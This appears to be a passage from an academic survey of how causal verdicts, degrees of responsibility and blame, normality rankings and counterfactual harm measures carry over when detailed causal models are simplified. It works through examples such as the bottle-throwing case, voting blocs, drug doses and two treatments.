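Merging states creates a difficulty, because the merged states may have different chances of leading to failure. The abstract model therefore gives a range of probabilities. To be safe, the method accepts a candidate only if

lowest probability of failure by way of the candidate > highest probability of failure without it.

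A small version of the car example shows how merging states can hide a cause. In the full model, the probability of failure is 0.345 by way of one particular state and 0.15 without it, so the state is a cause. The first abstract model merges this state with two others. From the merged state, the chance of failure can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The car reaches the merged state with probability 0.5, so the guaranteed probability of failure through it is only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Since this is less than 0.15, the search finds no cause. After the method splits the merged state into its three parts, it recovers the original probabilities and finds the cause.

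Rafieioskouei and colleagues prove that any cause found in the abstract model is a cause in the full one. The abstraction must also respect the variables that the actual and counterfactual cases have to share. It can do this by merging states only in ways that preserve these variables, or by dividing the chain into parts within which every path has the same sequence of values for them. With the second method, the number of paths can grow exponentially.

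If the search finds no cause, the method must choose a merged state to split. One rule picks the state that combines the most different behaviours, and the other picks the state with the widest range of failure probabilities. The average times over ten runs, in seconds, include the following:

| System | States in full model | Full model | Split by number of behaviours | Split by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
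| Lunar lander | 192 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Lunar lander | 14,200 | 37.20 | 3.39 | 5.07 |
| Car | 27,547 | 18.37 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| F-16, target altitude | 403 | 13.19 | 39.63 | 6.15 |
| F-16, target altitude | 6,535 | 7,463.79 | 490.26 | 319.52 |
| F-16, target speed | 13,842 | 9,582.02 | 634.01 | 396.12 |

For the largest F-16 model, abstraction reduced the search time from about 2 hours 40 minutes to under 7 minutes, but for some small models it was slower than searching the full model. The timings are good evidence of speed. Because the simulators were originally deterministic and the team added noise with randomly generated probabilities, the causes found are not evidence about how real aircraft fail.

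### What models with different variables must share

The search methods test one candidate at a time. Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, instead looks for a general standard for when two models agree on all the essential causal information about their shared variables. He considers only cases where variables are dropped and leaves merging variables to future work.

An obvious standard is one that Beckers takes from Halpern's work and calls conservative equivalence. It requires the two models to agree, in every context, about the results of all interventions on the shared variables. Beckers considers this too weak. In one of his examples, the relevant equations are

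- B = A and not C
- E = B or C or F

If we drop B, the equation for E becomes E = A or C or F. The results of interventions on the remaining variables do not change. But when A and C are both 1, the smaller model gives them the same role, although in the larger model C blocks the only route from A to E. The coarse bottle model has the same flaw, since it treats the two throws alike.

His alternative has two parts. The first, *functional equivalence*, concerns which values are sufficient for which others. Values are directly sufficient for an outcome if they guarantee it whatever values the other variables take, and sufficient if a chain of such guarantees leads to it. In the detailed bottle model, Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits, and her hit guarantees that the bottle shatters. Billy's throw does not guarantee that his rock hits, so it is not sufficient for the shattering. In the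 coarse model, his throw is directly sufficient for the shattering. The two models are therefore not functionally equivalent, and the coarse model fails this standard without any prior assumption about who caused what.

*Structural equivalence* requires the models to agree about which changes can lead step by step to which other changes, both in general and in each context, with other variables at their actual values. Beckers allows steps between groups of variables, so the number of routes does not matter. For example, E = 2C should be equivalent to a model in which A = C, B = C and E = A + B.

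Neither condition implies the other. Suppose X = D, V = D, and Y = (V and X) or D. Dropping V gives Y = D, and the two models are functionally equivalent. But X can affect Y in the larger model if someone sets V to 1 while D is 0, whereas X cannot affect Y in the smaller model. Beckers calls two models *causally equivalent* if they meet both conditions. He proves that functional equivalence is strictly stronger than conservative equivalence. He also shows that if one variable can affect another in the smaller of two conservatively equivalent models, it can also do so in the larger one.

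None of this is a theorem about actual causes. Beckers suggests that a good definition of actual causation should give the same verdict in causally equivalent models, and plans to judge definitions by that test. The Halpern–Pearl definitions fail it. Beckers notes that removals of the kind Gallow permits preserve causal equivalence. One such removal, dropping only the left-hand track from the railway example, also removes the witness for the switch, so the switch no longer counts as a cause under these definitions. Anyone using them therefore needs to keep the witness, even if the smaller model is causally equivalent to the larger one.

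Causal equivalence can also rule out simplifications that many people would regard as improvements. For example, it doesn't allow dropping both tracks from the model, because the switch would then have no influence on the train's arrival, even under interventions.

### What each condition costs

The conditions differ greatly in how much they restrict simplification. The whole-cluster condition adds no restriction for but-for causes, and in the bottle example it requires keeping one extra variable if Suzy's rock always arrives first. Causal equivalence requires preserving information about every shared variable in every context, including information that may never be needed.

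| Condition | What carries over | What the modeller must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-cluster witness | Verdicts on single events under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition | A successful witness, as one or more whole clusters, for each hidden cause of interest |
| Sound abstraction of actions, Banihashemi and colleagues | From high to low: the action that last brought about the effect, and earlier causes if the starting point is fully known | A high-level action for everything that happens, and any temporary lapse of the effect |
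| Merged runs, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour | Causes found in the simplified models | Differences between states that lead to different outcomes |
| Merged states with noise, Rafieioskouei and colleagues | Causes found in the abstract model | Enough separate states to keep the two probability ranges apart |
| Causal equivalence, Beckers | Sufficiency and step-by-step influence, but not Halpern–Pearl verdicts | Every variable whose removal would change either |

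They also differ in how much a modeller must know before simplifying. To apply the whole-cluster condition, the modeller has to find the witnesses in the low-level model, which may be as hard as finding the causes there. The abstraction-refinement methods can start with a crude simplification and restore detail only where the search requires it. But a failed search is inconclusive, so an engineer cannot use these methods to show that a controller's decision did not cause a crash.

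## How responsibility and blame depend on the grouping of variables

An event can be a cause of an outcome in two models but have a different degree of responsibility for it in each. The best-known measure of responsibility counts the variables that would have to change, so the score depends on how the modeller divides the situation into variables.

### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), start from an election. If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, each of his voters seems less responsible for the victory than if he had won 6–5. Their measure gives 0 to an event that is not a cause of the outcome. A cause gets

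1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the event. In the 6–5 election every winning vote is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. In the 11–0 election five other voters must switch first, which gives 1/6.

The measure builds on the original Halpern–Pearl definition. Only the changes a witness makes to actual values count towards k, so holding a variable at its actual value does not increase k.

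In the detailed bottle model, Suzy's throw becomes decisive if we hold Billy's hit at its actual value of 0. This changes no variable from its actual value, so k = 0 and Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1. Billy's throw is not a cause, so his degree is 0. If we drop the two hit variables, Suzy's throw is decisive only if we suppose that Billy did not throw. That is one change, so her degree is 1/2, and by symmetry so is Billy's. Merging the hits into one variable has the same effect as dropping them.

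For the detailed model, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in their introduction but 1 in their worked example. Their definition implies 1. The figure of 1/2 is correct if we exclude situations in which Billy throws, Suzy does not, and his perfectly accurate rock still misses, because we must then suppose again that Billy did not throw. With that restriction, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 at both levels, but Billy's still goes from 0 to 1/2.

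### Ninety-nine yes votes

Suppose all 99 voters vote yes on a proposition that needs 50 votes. A single vote becomes decisive once 49 others have switched to no, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/50.

Now group the voters into three blocs of 33 and keep only the totals. This high-level model is right about every counterfactual that concerns whole blocs. If one bloc had voted no, the other two would still have carried the proposition with 66 votes. But if a second bloc had cast only 16 yes votes, the first would have been decisive, because without it the total is 49. That takes a change to one variable, so each bloc has degree 1/2. The same calculation works for other groupings:

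| Grouping | Changes needed (k) | Degree of each group | Sum over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 single voters | 49 | 1/50 | 1.98 |
| 33 groups of 3 | 16 | 1/17 | 1.94 |
| 9 groups of 11 | 4 | 1/5 | 1.80 |
| 3 groups of 33 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| 1 group of 99 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The scores of the 33 members of a bloc add up to 33/50, or 0.66, but the bloc itself scores 0.5. Scoring all 33 votes together in the low-level model doesn't give 0.5 either. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), which extends the measure to causes made of several events, gives 0 to any combination that fails minimality. The 33 votes fail it because each vote is a cause by itself under the older definitions. If we waive minimality, the score is 1/18, because 17 further votes have to change.

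These differences arise because k counts the variables that change and ignores how much each one changes. Taking 17 votes from a bloc counts as one change, just like switching one person's vote. Including causes further upstream as variables can also alter the degree of responsibility. The election described by Beckers and Halpern includes the advertisements as variables. Suppose that without the first advertisement, 49 of voter 3's 98 fellow voters would have voted no. Cancelling the advertisement is then a single change that makes her vote decisive, so her degree of responsibility rises from 1/50 to 1/2. If the modeller treats the advertisement as a background condition instead of a variable, her degree returns to 1/50.

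Responsibility also depends on which values the variables can take. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters who control 8 and 3 votes and both back the winner. If neither can split their votes, the smaller voter is not a cause and has responsibility 0. If they can, the larger voter could split 4–4, so the smaller voter has responsibility 1/2. The same would be true if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had 1,000.

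### Other ways of counting

Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each variable a weight and replacing the formula with

weight of X / (weight of X + weight of W),

where W is the lightest set of variables that serves as a witness. Their example is a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say that both people have degree 1/2 under the unweighted measure and that weights would assign more to the first. In fact both have degree 1, because the porch would have held if either had stayed away. Weights do not separate them either, since W is empty and the formula gives 1 whatever the weights are.

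Weighting each bloc by its membership does not make the election scores add up, because a bloc then gets 33/(33 + 33), which is still 1/2. It works better to weight each change by the smallest number of low-level votes that would bring it about. Lowering a bloc from 33 to 16 means changing 17 votes, and 33/(33 + 17) is 33/50, the combined score of the members. For this unanimous election, the rule gives matching totals for any bloc of up to 50 voters. But these weights come from the low-level model, so someone would have to supply them along with the abstraction map. They also don't correct Billy's score, which changes because the hits are missing.

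Two other variants in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* are no more stable. In one, responsibility halves with each change needed, so a voter gets 1/2⁴⁹ and a bloc gets 1/2. The other counts how many of the possible changes would make the event decisive, and gives the voter with 3 votes 3/8. If we count every way the others could have voted, a single voter is decisive in about 8% of cases and a bloc of 33 in about 74%. Some psychological evidence supports this counting approach. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the original measure matches people's judgments qualitatively, but later experiments suggest that people also consider how many ways a vote could become decisive.

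Halpern's modified definition of 2015 needs a different count, because its witnesses hold variables only at their actual values. His 2016 book, *Actual Causality*, introduces the measure under the heading "A Naive Definition of Responsibility". The usual adaptation takes the size of the smallest cause that includes the event, adds the number of variables held fixed in the witness, and divides 1 by the total. In the detailed bottle model, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, with one variable held fixed, so she scores 1/2. In the coarse model, the two throws together are the cause, with nothing held fixed, so she again scores 1/2, but Billy's score still rises from 0 to 1/2. Each vote still scores 1/50 and each bloc 1/2, because reversing the result takes 50 votes or two blocs.

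*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) formulates an all-or-nothing notion of responsibility that requires an agent's act to be a cause of the outcome under the modified definition, and counts every part of a joint cause as a cause. Billy meets this causal condition in the coarse model but fails it in the detailed one.

Work on groups has used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a total among players. If players join a coalition one at a time, each player's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which their arrival changes the result. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses it to compare players within one model, and contrasts this with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is meant to be comparable across models. In the unanimous election, each voter gets 1/99 and each bloc gets 1/3, so in this case the voters'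 shares add up to their bloc's share.

A group's responsibility does not, in general, equal the sum of its members' responsibilities. In the paper's running example, players 1 and 3 can together bring about the outcome, and so can players 2 and 3. Chockler and Halpern's approach would give all three players 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If we treat players 1 and 2 as a single player, that player and player 3 are both needed for the outcome and get 1/2 each, whereas players 1 and 2 had a combined share of 1/3 when counted separately. The Shapley values sum to 1 under any grouping, but grouping can still shift responsibility from one party to another.

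### Blame and what the agent believed

Responsibility depends on what actually happened, while blame also depends on what the agent believed. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner, knowing that exactly one of their rifles is loaded but not which one. The marksman with the loaded rifle has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, each has degree of blame 1/10.

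Formally, the agent's beliefs before acting are a probability distribution over situations, where a situation is a causal model together with a context. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility:

blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility of the act in it).

To compute blame in a high-level model, we therefore have to translate the agent's beliefs too. The natural rule is to apply the context map to them, as we do for the distribution over contexts. If the degree of responsibility were the same at both levels in every situation the agent thought possible, the degree of blame would also be the same.

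Chockler and Halpern's Suzy considers four situations equally likely. The last column shows what happens to her scores if we drop the hits:

| Situation | Detailed model | Hits dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 0 | 0 |
| Billy throws extra hard and both rocks hit together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both throw and Suzy's rock hits first | 1 | 1/2 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 1 |
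| **Degree of blame** | **5/8** | **1/2** |

The coarse model does not distinguish the case where the rocks hit together from the case where Suzy's hits first. This affects her blame even though she cannot tell in advance which will happen. The detailed model gives the two cases an average score of 3/4, while the coarse model gives 1/2. No fixed high-level score could be right for every agent, because the average depends on how likely the agent thought each case was. Someone who knows only that Suzy put probability 1/2 on "we both throw" can conclude that her low-level blame is between 1/2 and 3/4.

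A different problem arises when the agent does distinguish between realisations. Suppose that 5 mg and 10 mg of a drug would each kill a certain patient, who would live without it. A model that merges the doses into "gives the drug" is right about every counterfactual. The doctor believes that 10 mg is fatal but wrongly believes that 5 mg is harmless. Her degree of blame is 0 if she gives 5 mg and 1 if she gives 10 mg, but the high-level model describes both acts in the same way. Her beliefs have no high-level counterpart, because she thinks the two doses have different effects. The abstraction map therefore has to work for every causal model the agent considered possible, as well as the true one.

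If the vial had no label and she thought the two doses equally likely, the difficulty would disappear. We could represent the difference between the doses as a difference in context, with the injection killing in one context and not in the other, each with probability 1/2. Her degree of blame would then be 1/2 at both levels. So merging realisations that an agent could not tell apart is safe if the high-level contexts still separate cases with different degrees of responsibility. The contexts in the coarse bottle model do not separate them.

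Courts may also ask what the agent should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 relative to his own beliefs, because he did not know about the danger. A lawyer could argue that he should have known and measured the patient's blood pressure, which would make his blame high. Stating that argument in full requires a model with a variable for blood pressure, even if dropping the variable leaves the drug's effect on this patient correct.

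Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* later defined blameworthiness relative to a probability over causal models and a utility function on outcomes. An abstraction map would have to carry over the utilities as well. This works only if the agent assigns the same utility to every realisation of a high-level outcome, or if we again use her probabilities to average the utilities of those realisations.

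### Normality rankings

Refusing to let Billy's accurate rock miss is an informal judgment about which situations are too strange to consider. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) makes such judgments part of the model by ranking worlds by normality, where a world assigns a value to every explained variable. This is the extension that kept the railway switch from being a cause. Normality can reflect what usually happens, what morality requires or what people have agreed on. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable.

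In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is antidote. The equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that either a match or lightning would have started, so the original definition makes the antidote a cause of survival, with degree of responsibility 1/2. Most people disagree. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) presents an earlier version of the approach, in which each world has a numerical rank. This version rules out the witness for the antidote because the assassin would have to poison the coffee, which is less normal than what he did, so the antidote is not a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* applies the same restriction to the degree of responsibility.

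For an abstraction to preserve these verdicts, the high-level model needs a ranking that matches the low-level one. The simplest sufficient condition is that, for any two low-level states s and t,

s is at least as normal as t exactly when τ(s) is at least as normal as τ(t).

The normality test then has the same result at both levels for every witness made of whole clusters. But the condition is demanding, because it requires s and t to be equally normal whenever they realise the same high-level state (τ(s) = τ(t)).

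If a normality ranking distinguishes between doses that the high-level model groups together, the low-level and high-level models can disagree about causes. Suppose a hospital's protocol prescribes 5 mg of the drug that kills at either dose, and we rank worlds only by how closely staff followed the protocol, so giving 5 mg is most normal, giving nothing is less normal, and giving 10 mg is least normal. If the doctor gives 10 mg, the world in which she gives nothing is more normal than the actual one, so it can serve as a witness and her act is a cause of death. If she gives 5 mg, that world is less normal than the actual one, and her act is not a cause. Both cases have the same high-level description, so any high-level ranking must treat them alike. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* describes a similar distinction in law. A court might count a seat belt below the legal standard as a cause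 of a death, but blame the circumstances of the accident if the belt met the standard and still broke.

The high-level value "gives the drug" is better split into "gives the prescribed dose" and "gives an overdose", although both have the same effect on the patient. If we instead ranked each high-level state by its most normal realisation, "gives the drug" would have the same rank as the 5 mg dose, and the doctor who gave 10 mg would no longer count as having caused the death.

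Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to judge whether one event is more of a cause than another. They compare each event's most normal witness, which *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) calls the "best witness". To preserve these comparisons, the map must keep the order among witnesses as well as their order relative to the actual world.

Leaving variables out can have some of the same effects as a ranking. In another example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Billy is ill and none of a hospital's 100 doctors treats him, though only one was assigned to him. With a variable for each doctor and no ranking, all 100 omissions are causes of his continued illness, each with degree of responsibility 1, because any of the doctors could have cured him. Only the assigned doctor is a cause if the model includes a ranking on which doctors normally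 treat only their own patients, or if it omits the variables for the other 99. A modeller who later adds those variables must also add the ranking, or the model will assign responsibility to the 99 doctors who were not assigned to Billy.

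## When harm judgments carry over

To judge whether an act harmed someone, we need a causal model, a measure of how good each outcome is for her, and a default to compare with. One formal account compares her outcome with what a default act would have produced in the same case. Another requires that the act be an actual cause of an outcome below a default level of wellbeing. An abstraction therefore has to preserve more for harm judgments to carry over under the second account than under the first.

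### Harm as a shortfall against a default act

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a chosen default act, such as a placebo or the standard treatment, and measure wellbeing with a utility function U. In a given context, the harm is

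max(0, U under the default act − U under the actual act).

If the context is uncertain, harm is averaged over the contexts that fit the evidence. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. In the causal model behind these figures, patients differ in three independent respects: 50% are robust, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient survives

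- without treatment if she is robust;
- with treatment 1 if she is robust or not resistant;
- with treatment 2 if she is not allergic.

Let survival have utility 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because anyone who dies on it would also have died untreated. Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients (0.5 × 0.2) who are both robust and allergic.

Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 40% and harms 10%, so benefit minus harm is 30 percentage points for both. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the act and the default. Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments, but they say doctors systematically prefer the first. To represent that preference, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where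 λ measures aversion to harm.

### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot reliably get the same preference without counterfactuals, for example by giving an artificial agent a lower score for deaths after treatment 2. They call an objective factual if it scores only the act, the circumstances and the actual outcome. An act is strictly harmful if some other act gives the user at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Their Theorem 4 assumes that the user's preferences among the default and two other acts depend at least partly on outcomes. Under this assumption, every factual objective gives its best score to a strictly harmful policy after some change in how outcomes come about, even if the agent relearns all the outcome probabilities.

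Swapping the two treatments shows why. Suppose the disease changes so that treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 never harms anyone, while survival rates stay at 50%, 80% and 80%. Because new data show the same rates as before, an agent that preferred treatment 1 for its scores will still prefer it, even though it is now the strictly harmful one.

The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. An interventionally consistent high-level model is enough to compute any factual objective that depends only on high-level states. The theorem therefore implies that interventional consistency is not, in general, enough to avoid harm.

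Richens and colleagues also apply their measure to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% but weakened the effect on symptoms by only 2%. Because the data came from randomised trials, the harm figures depend on the model's assumption that a patient's random variation is the same at every dose.

### Harm as causing an outcome below a default utility

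Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build on the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. They state it in a contrastive form: an act x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if switching to x′, with some witness held at its actual values, would have led to o′. Their model has a single outcome variable O, a utility u for each outcome, and a default utility d. An act x harms a person if

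- **H1.** the actual outcome o is worse than the default, u(o) < d; and
- **H2.** for some alternative act x′ and some better outcome o′, x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′.

The harm is strict if a third condition (H3) also holds, namely that she would not have been worse off if x′ had happened with nothing held fixed.

For example, an autonomous car steers into the safety fence to avoid a stationary car, which injures the driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him more severely. If we hold fixed that this collision does not happen, but the car does not steer into the fence, Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore harmed him, but not strictly. Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If "alert Bob" is added as a third option, the harm is strict.

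A model that omits the option to alert Bob is not an abstraction of Bob's model, because an abstraction must map every low-level state to a high-level one. Merging "alert Bob" with "do nothing" would make counterfactuals wrong, because Bob is unhurt if the car alerts him and severely injured if it does nothing. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what the car could have done, which a condition on abstraction cannot settle.

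Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

using whichever alternative gives the largest result. The minimum prevents the formula from demanding the impossible. If a 20% tip is the default on a $100 bill but the diner has only $5, leaving $1 harms the waiter by 0.04, not 0.19.

They take being cured as the default for both treatments and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients, because 20% die on it and four fifths of those would have survived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills. These include 4% of patients who would have died whatever the doctor did, but treatment 2 still harms them because it kills them before the disease can.

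Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline and that any act is trivially harmless compared with itself. If treatment 1 is the default instead, treating nobody harms 30% of patients. This answers the objection, but it leaves the choice of default to the user, and an abstraction must preserve that choice too.

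### What the first account needs from an abstraction

The harm in a particular case, as Richens and colleagues define it, is the same at both levels if three conditions hold. Every low-level context must have a high-level counterpart that gives matching outcomes for the actual act and the default act. Each low-level state must have the same utility as its high-level description. The low-level default must match the high-level one. Both utilities in the formula, and therefore their difference, are then the same at both levels. Expected harm also carries over if we can state the evidence about the case in high-level terms.

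The first condition fails if we merge the two treatments into a single value, "treated". The merged model is interventionally consistent because 80% survive on either treatment, but it gives only one figure for the harm of being treated, when the correct figures are 0 for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2. Keeping the treatments separate is not enough, because a model that swaps them fits the same survival rates but attributes the 10% to treatment 1. The wrong equation in the drug and genotype example similarly reversed who was harmed.

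The second condition can fail even when every high-level counterfactual is correct. Suppose health in a low-level model ranges from 0 (dead) to 100, and utility equals health. In the high-level model, health is only "dead" or "alive". A drug lowers a patient's health from 70 to 30. She is alive with or without the drug, so the high-level harm is 0, but the low-level harm is 40.

Averaging the utilities of the realisations does not solve this. Suppose the drug lowers utility from 70 to 30 for half of all patients and raises it from 30 to 70 for the other half. The average for "alive" is 50 with or without the drug, so the high-level model correctly shows no effect on expected utility. But it also gives an expected harm of 0. The true figure is 20, because expected harm counts the losses without subtracting the gains.

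Finer categories reduce the possible error in harm. If the realisations of each high-level outcome differ in utility by at most ε, we can use the midpoint of their range as the high-level utility. Each of the two utilities in the formula is then off by at most ε/2, so the harm is off by at most ε. For example, health bands 10 points wide would keep the error within 10 points.

An example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin has the same structure. Veronica saves Betty from drowning but breaks her arm while pulling her out. The rescue did not harm Betty if the model includes only "rescued" and "drowned", but it did if the model also includes a rescue that leaves her arm intact and the default is being saved unhurt. The coarser model treats being rescued with a broken arm and being rescued unhurt as the same outcome.

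The third condition fails if the default depends on something the high-level model leaves out. Suppose a hospital's guideline is to give treatment 1 to patients who are allergic to treatment 2, and treatment 2 to everyone else. Relative to this guideline, giving everyone treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, and so does giving everyone treatment 2. A high-level model can treat the allergy as background and still correctly represent what each treatment would do to each patient. But if its default is one of the two treatments, that treatment gets a harm of 0 instead of 16%. If its default is to give treatment 2 to a random 80% of patients and treatment 1 to the rest, the harms are 12.8% for treatment 1 and 3.2% for treatment 2, which are also wrong. The high-level default has to be a rule that varies with the context.

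### Preempted harm

On the account of harm given by Beckers and colleagues, harm judgments carry over only if the abstraction preserves the utilities, the default, and the actual causes with their alternatives. When the act is a single variable at both levels, the argument about witnesses made of whole clusters also applies to harm, so an act that harms someone in the high-level model harms her at least as much in the low-level one. But a harm in the low-level model can be absent from the high-level model if every witness for it involves a dropped variable or only part of a cluster.

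Beckers and colleagues use a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the comparative account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. The case has the same structure as the two rocks and the bottle, so on their definition the heart attack did harm him, as long as the model keeps a variable for whether the cannonball killed him. Without that variable, only the heart attack and the cannonball together count as harming him, even though he was already dead when the cannonball hit.

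Merging can hide a harm in the same way. In another of their examples, a parent who must choose which of two children will live chooses the first, and the second dies. Choosing the other child would have been equally bad. But if each child's survival is a separate variable, we can hold the first child's survival fixed, switch the choice, and get an outcome in which both live, so the parent's choice strictly harms her. If a single variable records who lives, there is no separate survival variable to hold fixed, so there is no harm. Every counterfactual that the second model can express has the same truth value in both models. Beckers and colleagues recommend combining everything that makes up the outcome into one variable, which would remove the harm they find in this case.

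The two treatments show that dropping variables can change a harm score. Treatment 2 scores higher than treatment 1 only because of the 4% of patients whom it kills and who would have died on either alternative. To count those deaths, we have to hold fixed that the disease did not kill these patients. We can't do that in a model that records only the treatment and whether the patient survived, so treatment 2's score drops to 16%.

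| Account and default | Model | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, no treatment | Causes of death included | 0% | 10% |
| Richens and colleagues, no treatment | Causes of death dropped | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues, being cured | Causes of death included | 16% | 20% |
| Beckers and colleagues, being cured | Causes of death dropped | 16% | 16% |

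The 16% figure for treatment 1 in the detailed model also depends on equations that Beckers and colleagues leave out. It holds only if treatment 2 does not cure the disease in the patients it kills. If it does cure them, the patient lives when we switch her to treatment 2 while holding fixed that no allergic reaction killed her. Treatment 1 then harms 20% as well.

The basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives the same result under these simplifications because it does not account for preemption. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have, the formula implies that Alice did not harm Bob. For such cases, Richens and colleagues add a path-specific version, which holds Eve's act at its actual value and implies that Alice did harm Bob. This version needs a separate variable for Eve's act, so it fails under the same simplifications as the other account.

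It also requires choosing which paths to count, and Richens and colleagues show that the equations do not determine the choice. In one case, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have identical causal models, but most people would say the thief harmed Bob, and many would say the shooter did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues count only the direct path in the first case and all paths in the second. Anyone who uses a high-level model for such judgments therefore also needs to know which paths to count.

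They also argue that defining harm in terms of actual causation counts some harmless acts as harmful. A soldier is drowning within range of two enemy sharpshooters. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter does not fire and suppose that the officer attempts a rescue, the soldier lives, so on the account of Beckers and colleagues the officer harmed him. The railway switch example has the same structure. A model without the sharpshooters implies that the soldier dies whatever the officer does, and therefore that the officer did not harm him, which is the verdict Richens and colleagues defend.

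### Failing to benefit

Not helping someone is often different from harming them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them, Robin is worse off than he would have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both accounts explain this with a default. For Richens and colleagues, the default act is not giving the clubs. For Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is Robin's utility without the clubs, so H1 fails. If Robin were Batman's caddie and had received clubs every season, the default would change and keeping them would count as harm.

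A default utility works less well when one omission has several effects. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice decides not to give Bob a golf club, and that Eve then robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding it. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility has to be higher than Bob's utility when he is robbed. But then Alice's decision also counts as harm, since Bob would have been above the default if she had given him the club. A default act avoids this problem because we can choose separate defaults for Alice and Eve.

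Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to vary with the context, so the context map must also avoid merging contexts that have different defaults. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he could reasonably expect in the United States, but not in much of Europe, even though the causal equations are the same in both places. A high-level model that merges American and European contexts can get every counterfactual right and still have no correct default utility.

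### Whether harm should depend on unobservable counterfactuals

Some statisticians reject this approach. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment decisions on outcomes that nobody can observe. They defend standard decision theory, which recommends treatment if it improves the average outcome for patients like this one. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), call the standard idea interventionist harm and contrast it with counterfactual harm. They warn that when the outcome is death, the counterfactual approach will in general select a policy under which more people die.

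The arithmetic supports the warning. The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* (2026) reads the proposal of Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, whom Dawid and Senn criticise, as a rule to treat only if

P(treatment saves the patient) > (1 + λ) × P(treatment kills a patient who would have lived).

With λ = 0, this is the standard rule. If treatment 2 is the only one available, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so anyone with λ above 3 would withhold it. Half of the patients would then die instead of a fifth.

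Defenders of counterfactual harm can answer that we sometimes do accept more deaths to avoid killing. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a hospital that could save five patients by taking the organs of a healthy passer-by. Adding up expected utilities favours taking the organs, but minimising harm does not if the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health. People disagree in such cases about how much worse it is to kill than to let die, and they would still disagree if we could observe the counterfactuals.

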